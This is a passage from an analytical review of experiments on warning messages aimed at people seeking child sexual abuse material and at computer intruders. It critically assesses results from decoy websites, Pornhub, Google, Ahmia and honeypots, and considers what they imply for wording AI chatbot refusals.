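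This substitution makes the results harder to interpret because everyone who turned back gave up something lawful. The experiment is therefore evidence of a chilling effect as much as of deterrence. *Online messages to reduce users' engagement with child sexual abuse material*, a review by Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, argues that warnings would work better against illegal material. That seems likely for a nervous newcomer, but someone with a strong interest in the material has more to gain by continuing.

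### Seven warnings on one site

In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) tested four warnings on the "barely legal" site, two about harm and two about the police or the law. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) added two offers of help and a police warning with a picture. The 2024 paper covers 474 people, but 100 of them are the unwarned visitors from the 2021 paper.

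CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives the wording of the first four warnings. Each began by saying that the women on the site were just above the legal age but might look younger. The table shows the rest of each message. The falls and their intervals were calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

| Theme | Message | People | Tried to enter | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
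|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | None | 100 | 73% | – |
| Harm to the viewer | The material may lead users to become aroused by children | 74 | 51–62% | 11–22 |
| Harm to the women shown | The women may suffer long-term distress | 65 | 51–62% | 11–22 |
| Police tracing | "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users" | 81 | 51% | 22 (8 to 36) |
| Illegality | "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest" | 99 | 48% | 25 (12 to 39) |
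| Police tracing, with a picture | The tracing message and an image of an arrest | 117 | 35% | 38 (26 to 50) |
| Offer of help | "Concerned about your porn use?" and the address of a support service | 120 | 40% | 33 (21 to 45) |
| Offer of help, with a picture | The same offer and an image suggesting reflection | 137 | 47% | 26 (14 to 38) |

All three police and legal warnings and both offers of help clearly reduced attempts to enter. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* that the harm messages had smaller effects that were not statistically reliable. With one harm message, 62% of visitors tried to enter, the highest share for any warning.

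The data don't establish that threats work better than descriptions of harm. The illegality warning beat the weaker harm message by about 14 points, with an interval from roughly −1 to +30. Even when one message has a reliable effect and another doesn't, the difference between them can be unclear.

The offers of help deterred visitors at least as well as the threats. When the messages were text only, 40% of visitors tried to enter after an offer of help and 51% after the police-tracing message, a gap that chance could easily produce. The result surprised Prichard and colleagues, who had not settled on an explanation when they wrote their review. The question "Concerned about your porn use?" may make people feel that someone has noticed them, embarrass them, or give them a moment to reconsider.

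The evidence on whether pictures help is inconsistent. The rate was 51% for the police warning alone and 35% when it included an image of an arrest, and the review concludes that the picture helped. For the offer of help, however, the rate was 47% with a picture and 40% without, and the 2024 paper concludes that images did not make warnings more effective. Seven messages make 21 pairs, so about one pair would look significantly different by chance even if all seven worked equally well.

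The best sign that content matters is the gap of about 22 points (interval roughly 7 to 36) between the plain offer of help and the weaker harm message. However, comparing a strong result with the weakest one exaggerates the difference, and the result is borderline after correcting for 21 comparisons. Among the five messages that made a threat or offered help, chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed about 13% of the time.

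These comparisons also may not be fully random. The 2021 paper describes random assignment to five groups and the 2024 paper to four, while the review describes all seven messages as part of one experiment. If the researchers added the later messages after the first four, different kinds of visitors may have seen them. All seven warnings were also compared with the same 100 people, so if those people happened to be unusually keen to enter, every warning would look more effective than it was.

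Harm messages may do better when the harm is to the reader and easy to believe. The review describes Silic and Back's field study of warnings shown to people about to install malicious software. Without a warning, 10% gave up, compared with 34% when the warning said the software was against security policy, 44% when it said the software was illegal and use was monitored, and 63% when it said the software could harm the user. The review classes the study as an uncontrolled experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the security policy warning, which was the least effective, was the most similar to a refusal that cites company policy.

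### The image-sharing experiment

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used the same fitness site to advertise a different decoy site, which offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded their own sexual picture of a woman. The 528 people who clicked on the advert were probably mostly Australian men aged 18 to 32.

Both warnings in this experiment said "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18". They carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, and linked to its website. One version added a nine-second animation of a man uploading a picture and being arrested.

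| Stage | No warning | Text | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the advert | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the fake site's front page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Tried to enter | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

The text warning reduced attempts to enter by 17 points (interval 5 to 29) and the animated one by 22 (interval 11 to 33). Both reductions are statistically reliable, but the 5-point difference between them is not. Its interval runs from about −4 to +15, so the animation could have made the warning a fair amount more effective or slightly less effective. Prichard and colleagues call the two warnings equally effective, but the data can't establish that.

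The group sizes are a bigger concern. The researchers say their randomisation method didn't guarantee equal groups. But if each visitor was equally likely to join any group, a split as uneven as 102, 177 and 249 would occur less than once in a trillion experiments. The software may have favoured some groups, which wouldn't bias the comparison. If the site instead lost some visitors' records, and those visitors were unusually likely to leave or to enter, the comparison could be biased.

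Many of the people this warning turned away had probably never planned to share an illegal image. The site asked for pictures of women, not girls, and some visitors may only have been curious about its pornography. Prichard and colleagues suggest that the warning made them worry about whether the site was legal. They count this as an extra benefit because it kept people away from a place where they might have decided to upload something. An AI company would benefit less from worrying curious but lawful users in the same way.

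### What the wording adds

None of these experiments included a plain screen asking only whether the visitor wanted to continue. Every warned visitor saw a full-screen notice with an exclamation mark and the word "warning", which required an extra click and gave them an extra chance to leave. Comparing warned with unwarned visitors therefore measures the combined effect of the wording and these other features.

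The extra page alone might turn some visitors away. In the image-sharing experiment, 6 of the 102 people who got no warning disappeared between the advert and the front page, perhaps because the page was slow to load. Suppose a plain screen would have turned away 15% of visitors to the "barely legal" site. That would cut attempts to enter from 73% to 62%, the same rate as with the weaker harm message. Only half of the police-tracing message's 22-point effect would then come from its wording. The 15% is invented, but these experiments don't rule it out.

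Similarly, in the Austrian licence-fee trial, getting any letter mattered far more than what the letter said. Ó Ciardha and colleagues did include a neutral message in their later trial on a working search engine. The wording changed how many people clicked on a link to help, but it had no measurable effect on how often people made banned searches.

A threat also adds less if people don't believe it. Prichard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adolescents thought the warning "police may be called" was less effective than adults did, perhaps because the adolescents knew more about technology and didn't believe the warning. The image-sharing warning avoided this problem by stating the law and making no claim about who was watching.

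### The "Effective" rating

CrimeSolutions rates online warning messages "Effective", meaning that such a programme is likely to achieve its intended result. The rating is based on two comparisons. One compares 99 visitors who read the illegality warning on the "barely legal" site with 100 who read nothing. The other compares 177 who read the plain-text warning on the image-sharing site with 102 who saw no warning. The rating therefore depends on 478 people, two messages about the law, one fitness website and one research team.

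The rating is not based on the harm messages, the police-tracing messages or the offers of help. Both studies used one-sided tests, which can detect a fall in attempts to enter but not a rise caused by reactance. This matters little here, because both falls are large enough to be significant in a two-sided test. A more serious problem is that the programme aims to keep people away from child abuse material, while the experiments measured clicks on fake sites that offered none. The rating is reasonable evidence that a legal warning makes many people turn back from a dubious site, but weak evidence that it reduces offending.

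### One click by a curious visitor

The experiments recorded only whether each person clicked a button. Prichard and colleagues call not clicking "desistance", but someone who turned back could have searched for a similar site a minute later without the researchers knowing. The researchers also deleted repeat records from the same internet address to avoid counting people twice, so their results can't show whether people came back for another try.

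The visitors were also very different from committed offenders, as they had come to read about fitness and then clicked on an advert. By contrast, *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* is an interview study of people arrested for viewing illegal images. Most participants said they had never seen a warning, and those who had didn't find it effective. One recalled a message about possibly illegal images and said, "I carried on." These interviews can't show how often warnings fail, though, because anyone whom a warning had stopped early on would probably not have been in the study.

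A warning that works at the moment of decision may have no lasting effect. In Westfal and von Heyden's *Single-exposure messages for child sexual abuse prevention* (2026), 2,019 adults in Spain and Portugal saw either a neutral message or one about preventing child sexual abuse. The prevention messages briefly affected people's feelings but didn't measurably change their knowledge, attitudes or intention to seek information. The participants were members of the general public, most of whom had no risky behaviour to change, so the trial is only indirect evidence about people looking for illegal material.

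Researchers at Medical School Berlin plan to test deterrence messages on pornography users who have searched for terms linked to abuse material (Safe Online, 2026). They want to find out which format best reduces such searches and encourages people to seek help.

### From a warning to a refusal

A visitor to the decoy site could ignore the warning and, as far as they knew, get what they wanted with one more click. A refused chatbot user has already been blocked, and another attempt may well fail. This difference could make a threat either more or less effective after a refusal.

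The decision rule suggests why a warning could be more effective after a refusal than on an open site. The misuser in the earlier example values success at 100. On an open site they would expect to succeed, so a warning that adds 5 to the expected punishment would hardly matter. After a refusal, they expect another attempt to have only a 10% chance of success, worth 10, and the same warning is enough to stop them.

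On the other hand, a refusal has already deterred many of the people whom a warning would stop. In the image-sharing experiment, about 78% of those who clicked past the text warning then tried to enter, compared with 64% of unwarned visitors who reached the same page, probably because the warning had filtered out the less determined. People who write again after a refusal have been filtered in a similar way, and none of the decoy experiments tested a second warning on people who had ignored the first.

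Applying the decoy results to refusals would therefore probably overstate how much wording can deter repeated attempts. The police-tracing warning cut attempts to enter by about 30%. If a sentence in a refusal had the same effect on GPT-4 Turbo users, who wrote again after about 14% of refusals, that rate would fall to about 10%. The decoy visitors also saw their warning only once. The review suggests changing a warning's appearance so that people keep noticing it.

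The closest match to the decoy in a chatbot would be a notice shown before a borderline answer, with the user still free to read the answer. For outright refusals, the offer of help is the most useful idea to test, because it did as well as the threats without claiming that anyone was watching. It would suit people worried about their own behaviour, such as someone who keeps asking for violent fantasies about a former partner, better than it would suit fraudsters.

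## Warnings shown to people searching for child abuse material

Visitors to the decoy websites could continue past the warning. Some real services instead block searches for child sexual abuse material and show a message. These blocked searches are the closest large-scale equivalent of an AI refusal, because the service rejects a typed request and the person can try another wording within seconds.

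Researchers have evaluated warning messages on the UK version of Pornhub, on Google Search and on Ahmia, a search engine for websites on the Tor network. Tor hides its users' internet addresses, so a website can't tell who is visiting. All three services filter out illegal results regardless of the message, so the studies mostly test the effect of adding a message to this filtering.

| | Pornhub UK | Google Search | Ahmia |
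|---|---|---|---|
| Message | A warning page, later with a simple chatbot | A new box about consequences and help, replacing one about reporting | Eight messages and a neutral one |
| Comparison | Other periods on the same site | Countries with no box | The neutral message |
| Random assignment | No | No | On every tenth day |
| How researchers could follow a person | Through a browser cookie | Within one search session | Not at all |

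### Searching again on Pornhub

In February 2021 Pornhub began showing UK users a warning page when they searched for a banned term. The page linked to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child protection charity. Smith (2024), in *Chatbots and warning messages*, explains that the charity interviewed arrested offenders and built its warnings around four points: viewing the images is a crime, it harms children, it has consequences for the viewer, and anonymous help is available. In March 2022 another charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, added a chatbot called reThink to the page. The chatbot gave fixed replies that steered people towards the helpline.

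In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) followed the project until August 2023. They counted 4.4 million warnings, about half of them shown before the chatbot was introduced. The number of times the chatbot appeared is less certain, because the Internet Watch Foundation recorded 2.8 million appearances while data from Pornhub's owner, Aylo, gave 2.2 million. The 4.4 million total uses the lower figure.

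The best-known result is that 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one warning. *The power of warnings to prevent online child sexual abuse* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026), a report from the charity behind the helpline, treats this as evidence that most users stopped offending "in that moment". The figure can't support that claim, because nobody knows how many people would have stopped after one search if they had seen no warning. In the chat logs discussed earlier, about 73% of people who sent GPT-4 Turbo a risky prompt would have left after one reply even if the model had answered.

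A "session" in these data lasts as long as a cookie stays in the browser, which was less than a day in about 69% of cases but could be weeks or months. Someone who uses a private window starts a new session each time, so one persistent person could appear as several people who each stopped after a single warning. Some of the banned terms were also ambiguous, and one user told the chatbot that they had typed a term by accident. People who never wanted illegal material had little reason to repeat the search.

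The full counts are more informative about persistence than the 82% figure. The table shows the share of sessions from May 2022 to April 2023 that went on to trigger a further warning, calculated from Scanlan and colleagues' figures.

| Warnings so far | Sessions that got this far | Triggered another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,178,513 | 18% |
| 2 | 394,420 | 29% |
| 3 | 115,014 | 40% |
| 4 | 46,379 | 43% |
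| 5 | 20,132 | 52% |
| 6 | 10,407 | 54% |

The percentages could have risen without warnings provoking anyone, because less determined searchers dropped out at each step and sessions with more warnings tended to last longer. But the table suggests that repeating a message to someone who has ignored it several times achieves little, since more than half of the sessions with six warnings went on to a seventh.

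Searches for banned terms also fell, from 0.101% of UK searches in July 2021, when the site showed only the warning page, to 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running. The share was 0.088% in July 2023, when Aylo had the chatbot switched off for most of the month. Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped to reduce searches.

That conclusion is doubtful. The three months are each a year apart, and there was no similar site without a chatbot to compare them with. Smith mentions that Aylo constantly updates its list of tens of thousands of banned terms, so the share could change even if people searched for the same things. When the chatbot came back in August 2023, the share was not measurably different from the period before the chatbot existed, although one month is a small sample. Only 1,656 users asked the chatbot for details of the helpline's services, which was its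 main purpose, so any large effect on searches must have come from seeing the chat window.

The evaluators had no data from before February 2021, so they couldn't estimate the effect of the warning page itself. Their study was still a step forward. Scanlan says in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* that several large platforms had used deterrence messages but that he had never seen a public evaluation of one.

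### Google's old and new messages

Google has shown a box above the results of searches for child abuse material since 2013. Until February 2025, the box mainly told people how to report illegal material, except in the UK, where it also offered help. Google then worked with outside experts on a new version, which told searchers that the material was illegal and harmful and could have serious consequences. The new version put confidential help ahead of support for victims and ways to report.

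Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, measured whether people searched for such material again in the same session. Google staff led the study, with co-authors from universities and some of the helplines listed in the new warning box. The study covered nine countries that got this box, including the United States, Germany, France and Australia. It excluded the UK because the old box there already linked to a helpline, and South Korea because Google had found no helpline there to link to.

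A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new box with everything else that changed in early 2025. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in places that didn't get the new message. If *T* is the share of sessions with a repeat search in the nine countries and *C* is the share in the comparison countries, the estimated effect is

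(*T* after − *T* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share fell from 30% to 27% in the nine countries and rose from 32% to 33% in the comparison countries. The estimate would be −3 − 1 = −4 percentage points.

The comparison countries were Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Google had never shown the box there, though it filtered their results in the same way. They resembled the nine countries in internet access, Google's share of searches, criminal law and the availability of anonymous help. The comparison helps account for changes that affected both groups, such as an update to Google's software for recognising these searches, but it can't show what would have happened in the nine countries without the box.

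The new box reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old one (95% interval 2.6 to 5.0), or about one session in 26. In European countries alone, the reduction was 5.6 points.

The estimate is valid only if the two groups of countries would have followed parallel trends had Google changed nothing. Umbach and colleagues found no sign of a difference before the launch, but had less than four weeks of earlier data to check. They also tried comparing people within the same country, such as English and Spanish speakers in the United States, since the new box covered only certain languages. People in the same country share the same news and laws, but these groups were already diverging before the launch, so the researchers couldn't use the comparison.

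In March 2025, the police case against a former Danish politician drew curious people to Google, many of whom probably typed one relevant query and left. This lowered the share of repeat searches in Denmark, one of only five comparison countries, and made Google's new warning box look less effective for a while. Because one event can shift such a small comparison group, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

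The effect also took about two weeks to become statistically clear and seemed to stabilize only after seven weeks. This delay is slightly surprising, because everyone who triggered the box in the nine countries saw the new version from the start. Some people may have needed to see it more than once, or the two groups of countries may have been diverging for other reasons.

Even if the new box caused the whole 3.8-point reduction, the study can't show how much of it came from the wording, because Google changed the text, layout and links together. The links alone probably explain little, since only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a help button. If all of those people would otherwise have searched again, the clicks would account for about a fifth of the reduction. The rest must have come from people who noticed the box but didn't click.

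One plausible explanation is that the old box gave instructions for reporting other people, while the new one was about the reader's own behaviour. In ten other countries, Google made smaller changes to the text without adding helplines, which could have been a closer test of wording alone. But the researchers couldn't find a suitable comparison group for those countries either.

### Nine messages on Ahmia

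The Ahmia experiment gives much better evidence about wording. Ahmia blocks 1,281 terms, including ordinary sexual terms, because its operators have found that broad sexual searches on Tor often come from people looking for abuse material. From 1 September to 9 November 2025, Ó Ciardha and colleagues varied the message shown after a blocked search. Each message linked to ReDirection, an anonymous online self-help programme for people who want to stop viewing sexual images of children.

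The neutral message only described the programme. The other eight covered four themes, each in a negative and a positive version:

- the law, including the risk of arrest and of losing relationships, a job or freedom;
- harm to children;
- the reader's ability to get help, which starts "with a single click";
- the reader's own shame, guilt and anxiety.

The site showed a different message each day for nine days, then on the tenth day chose one of the nine at random for each search. It ran this ten-day cycle seven times. The seven random days give the cleanest comparison because anything unusual about a day affected all nine messages.

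On those days, 12.17% of the neutral warnings led to a click for help. All eight other messages led to clicks more often. The most effective was the negative harm message, which told readers that searching for and viewing the images adds to the harm. It multiplied the odds of a click (clicks divided by warnings without a click) by 1.76, which corresponds to a click rate of about 19.6%. The least effective of the eight, a message about distress, multiplied the odds by only 1.12, which corresponds to about 13.4%.

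Part of the eight messages' advantage over the neutral message may come from their closing invitation to take "the first step" to change behaviour, which the neutral message lacked, rather than from their themes. But the invitation can't explain the gap of about 6 points between the harm message and the weakest distress message, because both included it. That gap is good evidence that the content of a warning can change what people do next.

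The statistics probably make small differences between messages look more reliable than they are, though. Ahmia doesn't identify users, so the 162,873 warnings on the random days went to an unknown number of people, and someone who searched twenty times could count as twenty independent readers. That wouldn't favour one message over another.

The page's layout also mattered. Before the experiment, Ahmia showed a more cluttered page, and 8.73% of warnings led to a click. This rose to 12.17% with the new page and neutral text, and the average for the whole campaign was 15.67%. About half of the increase therefore seems to have come from the new page and half from the messages, though Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider this split tentative.

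In an earlier study, Ó Ciardha and two colleagues asked people to rank possible search warnings. Participants expected messages about the law and harm to deter searches, and messages about distress and personal control to encourage people to seek help. On Ahmia, however, the harm messages attracted the most clicks for help and the distress messages the fewest. The ratings of refusal styles discussed earlier could be just as misleading about how users respond.

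### Why banned searches didn't fall

None of the messages measurably changed how often people made banned searches on Ahmia. Chance alone would produce differences between messages at least as large as those observed about 77% of the time (*p* = 0.769). Banned searches made up 15.83% of all searches in the ten weeks before the campaign and 15.84% in the ten weeks during it.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures had already discouraged the people who were easiest to deter. Banned searches on Ahmia fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while total searches doubled. But there was still plenty of room for a further fall, with about 22,000 blocked searches a day during the study, according to *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a summary from Protect Children, the Finnish charity that led the project. Their explanation works only if the remaining searchers were unusually stubborn or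 were newcomers who hadn't yet seen a message.

First-time searchers are a problem for any study of this kind, because people see a message only after they search, so it can't prevent their first attempt. If half of all banned searches were repeats and a message prevented a fifth of those, total banned searches would fall by only a tenth. The interval for the message with the lowest search rate included a fall of that size, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

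The daily rotation may also have hidden longer effects. If the harm message persuaded someone on Monday to stay away for a month, banned searches would also fall on the following days, when Ahmia was showing other messages. The comparison between messages would miss most of that effect. The comparison with the previous ten weeks should include it, but that estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a fall to about 12.4% to a rise to about 17.5%.

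The Google and Ahmia results don't contradict each other, because Google's researchers could see whether the same session contained a second search, while Ahmia's could only count searches from all users combined. A reduction of 3.8 percentage points in sessions with a repeat search might not have shown up in Ahmia's totals. AI companies therefore have reason to measure retries by account or conversation, since the overall number of harmful requests isn't sensitive enough to test a change in wording.

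The earlier decline is also weak evidence that the messages worked. Ahmia had been removing illegal results and blocking searches as well as displaying warnings, so people may have learned that searching there was pointless. The same applies to Google, which by 2018 had reported a thirteenfold reduction in such searches after introducing its first warning. In terms of the decision rule, both search engines lowered the chance of success while changing the message.

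Blocking doesn't end the searches. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024), an analysis of five years of Ahmia queries, found that 25 of the 100 most common searches in January 2023 were still for abuse material, although Ahmia had been filtering results and directing people to help for some time.

### When nobody can be traced

Ahmia is relevant to AI refusals because its users have good reason not to fear identification. Warnings that police can trace internet addresses are at least plausible on ordinary websites, and they reduced attempts to enter the decoy sites. Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider such warnings less credible on Tor and didn't test one.

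In the earlier example, the chance of punishment for a harmful chatbot request was 0.9% if a company could trace 20% of the accounts involved. If it could trace only 0.1%, the chance would fall to 0.0045%. A punishment of severity 500 would then add 0.02 to the expected penalty for trying again, down from 4.5. Sterner wording in the refusal can't make up for that drop unless the user greatly overestimates the risk.

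Some people overestimate the risk of being caught. Several people who called Stop It Now after seeing a warning on Pornhub were in a panic. They worried that they were on a watch list, that someone had reported them to the police or that they would go to prison. Several told staff that nothing like this had happened before. The callers are a tiny and unrepresentative group, since Scanlan and colleagues could link only 46 people to the project, but they show that a message on a screen can make someone feel identified. Other callers were annoyed and wanted technical support, hoping the helpline could remove the warning so they could continue.

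The legal messages on Ahmia also drew more clicks for help than the neutral message, and roughly as many as the messages about personal control, even though arrest must have seemed unlikely to many readers. Readers may have feared getting caught in some other way, or the messages may have appealed to their conscience, which can work even when people can't be traced.

Google's users were traceable and Ahmia's weren't, but the studies don't show that this is why only Google's message reduced searches. They measured different things, and people who search on Tor have already taken some trouble to hide. A fair test would show the same message, with and without a sentence about tracing, to users who can be identified and users who can't. An AI company could run this test on its paying customers and its anonymous visitors. If fear of tracing matters, the sentence about tracing should reduce retries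 more among the paying customers.

*Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots* (2026) suggests that people who find sites through the Ahmia search engine may be less experienced than offenders who already know where to look. The Ahmia data are too imprecise to rule out that wording reduces searches among these less experienced users. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to stop experts.

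### Deterring people and redirecting them

A message can deter people from searching further or redirect them to help, and it can do one without the other. Someone who closes the browser in alarm has stopped, at least for the moment, without getting help. Someone else may open the help page, read it for a minute and go back to searching.

According to Safe Online, a fund that supports research on child safety, most earlier evidence was about deterring behaviour in the moment. The Ahmia experiment, by contrast, produced clear evidence of redirection but none of deterrence. Google's new message seems to have both deterred and redirected people, though far more stopped searching than clicked for help.

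The share of people who click varies enormously between services:

| Service | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub UK | Visits to the helpline's website per appearance of the chatbot | About 0.02% |
| Google, nine countries | Sessions with a click on a help button | 0.73% |
| Mega | Clicks for help per warning | 1–2% |
| Ahmia, neutral message | Clicks for help per warning | 12.2% |
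| Ahmia, negative harm message | Clicks for help per warning | 19.6% |

Mega, an encrypted file-storage service, shows a warning when someone opens a disabled link to abuse material. The measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gaps between services are far larger than the gap between the best and worst messages on Ahmia. One likely reason is that some pages gave people more to do than others. Ahmia's warning left little to click apart from the help link and a survey. Google still listed educational and news results below its box, and many Pornhub users went back to lawful videos.

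People can try something else even more easily after an AI refusal than after a warning on Pornhub, because the box for typing another request is directly below the refusal. Click rates on a help link in a chatbot might therefore be closer to Google's than to Ahmia's, however well the company words the refusal.

Placement can make a large difference. During the Covid-19 pandemic, clicks from Google's UK warning to Stop It Now suddenly fell from about 200 a week to none. Google later found that a redesign meant to simplify the warning had accidentally removed the link. Smith and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment on design and language, but the drop mainly reflects the missing link. A 2025 change to the UK warning is more informative. Help moved above the option to report material, the text changed, and the share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5% in the month before to 1.7%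 in the month after.

On Microsoft's search engine, Bing, the click rate in the UK rose by 47% after several changes in 2025, including a clearer pointer to the helpline and the word "confidential". The published figure covers all the changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of "confidential". That effect would be useful to know because fear of exposure is one of the main reasons people don't seek help.

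Responses to warnings also tend to decline over time. On Pornhub, requests for information about the helpline fell faster than banned searches did, and the click rate on Mega's warning has declined since it went live in May 2024. People may stop noticing a message they have seen many times. Those willing to get help may also have clicked early, leaving a growing share of readers who weren't interested. New wording should help if people have stopped noticing the message, but not much if the remaining readers don't want help.

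### What people say they did

Surveys can capture effects that logs don't record. Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 responses from people searching for abuse material on Ahmia and found that 34% remembered seeing a warning at some point. In the charity's later summary, based on over 6,000 searchers, 17% of those who had seen a warning said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it.

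The last figure combines thinking about a change with making one. Everyone who answered had just searched for abuse material again, so the warning hadn't made them stop for good, though they may have searched less often than before. Anyone who had stopped would no longer trigger the survey, so it can't show how often warnings lead people to stop permanently.

### Leaving the service

None of the three evaluations could detect whether people moved to another service. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that someone who closes Google after reading the message looks the same in the logs as someone who closes it and opens Tor. Scanlan and colleagues similarly note that Pornhub users may have concluded only that the site didn't have what they wanted.

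Smith and colleagues are less cautious in the charity's own report. They estimate that the charity's warnings appeared 70 million times across all platforms in 2024 and 2025 and led to nearly 700,000 clicks for help, about 1%. They describe most of the other 99% as "simply disrupted". Some of those people surely gave up, but the figure also includes people who ignored the message, searched again or went elsewhere, and people who triggered it by mistake.

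*More than 70 million warnings sent* (Carroll, 2026) lists ChatGPT among the services that now display similar messages. Smith and colleagues plan experiments with two companies, one in pornography and one in AI, that will show users different messages at random. The project is due to end in June 2027. If the AI company records repeat requests as well as clicks on the help link, the experiment could directly test whether the wording of a refusal changes what people ask for next.

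## Warnings to computer intruders and to buyers of online attacks

Computer intruders ought to be harder to deter than people who type banned terms into a search engine, because they have already committed a crime and many know how to hide. Criminologists have tested warnings on intruders using decoy computers, another form of honeypot. Intruders typically use software that scans the internet for machines accepting remote logins and then tries one password after another. Once the software gets in, the decoy displays either a warning or nothing, and a hidden program records what happens next.

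As on the decoy websites, the warning doesn't block anything, so any deterrent effect depends on the message.

### Shorter visits to decoy computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiments. One used 86 decoy computers, which recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the other used 502, which recorded 3,768. The warning made visits shorter, but it didn't make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of repeat intrusions. On repeat visits, the shortening effect was weaker on computers with a fast internet connection. One likely reason is that intruders have more to gain by staying on these computers, which are more useful for purposes such as attacking other machines.

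A shorter visit is a case of restrictive deterrence, but it isn't necessarily less harmful, because someone who feels watched may work faster.

Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, looked at whether intruders typed any commands. Their decoy computers, on a large American university's network, displayed either a message about surveillance or no message. The message made intruders less likely to type commands during a first intrusion, but only if the intrusion was long. In later intrusions on the same computer, its effect depended on whether anyone had typed commands there before. Wilson and colleagues call this "modest support" for deterrence.

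If warnings shorten some visits, as Maimon and colleagues found, the intruders who stay long despite a warning may differ from those who stay long without one. Comparing long visits with and without a warning would then not be a fair test, even though the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

### A friendly note and two threats

An experiment at a Chinese university compared messages that differed much more in tone. Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, describe three:

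- a friendly note that congratulated the intruder on getting in, asked them not to harm the system and ended "Sincerely, Over-worked admin";
- a long legal warning that the institution monitored the system and might give evidence of crime to the police;
- a short threat that began "We have acquired your IP address" and promised no consequences if the intruder logged out now.

A fourth group saw no message. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Hattie Jones found that the friendly note reduced the use of commands, while both threats increased it.

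The published counts fit the result for the friendly note. Intruders got into the decoys 1,548 times and typed at least one command in 478 of those intrusions. If the intrusions were split equally among the four groups, intruders typed commands in 21% of cases after the friendly note, 34% after no message and 34% to 35% after the threats. This check is rough because the equal split is an assumption. It gives no sign that threats reduced activity, but it doesn't confirm that they increased it.

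The friendly note gave intruders little reason to fear detection. Howell and colleagues suggest that it could even make a system look unguarded. If the note worked, it was probably because it was courteous, which Cornish and Clarke would class as reducing provocations. Polite AI refusals may deserve a similar test on people who enjoy beating a system.

Howell and colleagues tested whether threats made intruders more careful by checking whether they began by looking around the system, for instance to see who else was logged in. About 62% did so after either threat, 61% after no message and 56% after the friendly note. Of 36 comparisons with the group that saw no message, only one was statistically significant, and chance would produce about two. The analysis left out everyone who typed nothing, and these may have been the people the messages deterred. Some intruders may not have understood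 the messages.

### Intruders with full control

Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that a warning made intruders with ordinary access to a computer less likely to explore it or change who could use its files. The warning had no such effect on intruders with administrative access, which gives full control of the machine.

*Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (Steinmetz, 2017) notes that most of the intruders in the experiment had administrative access. These were the intruders who ignored the warning. Across all intruders, the warning had no statistically significant effect on either kind of action, according to *David Maimon*, a Crime and Justice Research Alliance page summarising the research. Because the effect appeared only in the smaller group, the experiment needs to be repeated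 before anyone relies on it.

Administrative access is also an imperfect measure of skill. An unskilled intruder may get it because their software happened to guess the administrator's password. The access itself may make a warning less frightening, because it makes the traces of a break-in easier to erase. The result fits the idea that warnings have less effect on capable offenders, but it doesn't show whether skill or access made the difference.

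### When nobody reads the warning

Many intruders are programs, and a bot that runs a fixed list of commands doesn't read warnings or fear arrest. *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022), a review of the banner experiments, calls this the most important criticism of the research.

Bots could hide a real effect. If a share *b* of intrusions is automatic and the warning affects only people, then

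measured effect = (1 − *b*) × effect on people.

Suppose a warning makes 20% of human intruders leave early, but bots carry out 90% of intrusions. The measured effect across all intrusions would be only 2 percentage points. To detect an effect a tenth of the size, researchers would need roughly a hundred times as many intrusions.

Bots could also make a warning seem to deter intruders when it doesn't. A program that expects a plain command prompt might fail when it receives a paragraph of legal text, which would end the visit early. About 69% of the intrusions at the Chinese university involved no typed commands. Some of those intruders may have been deterred, but a program that only collects working passwords would leave the same record.

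Later experiments haven't settled the question. According to Moneva and colleagues, one replication also found that warnings shortened visits, but Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, disputed that result and found no effect on first or repeat intrusions. A 2021 experiment found fewer repeat intrusions after one message, but the effect was very small. *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots* reports that surveillance had no significant effect on attacks overall, although it changed the behaviour of attackers from a few countries.

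The decoy experiments are therefore only weak evidence for or against warnings deterring people. An AI company testing different refusals would have the same problem if scripts sent many of the repeated requests, and it would need to separate those from requests typed by hand.

### People who pay for attacks

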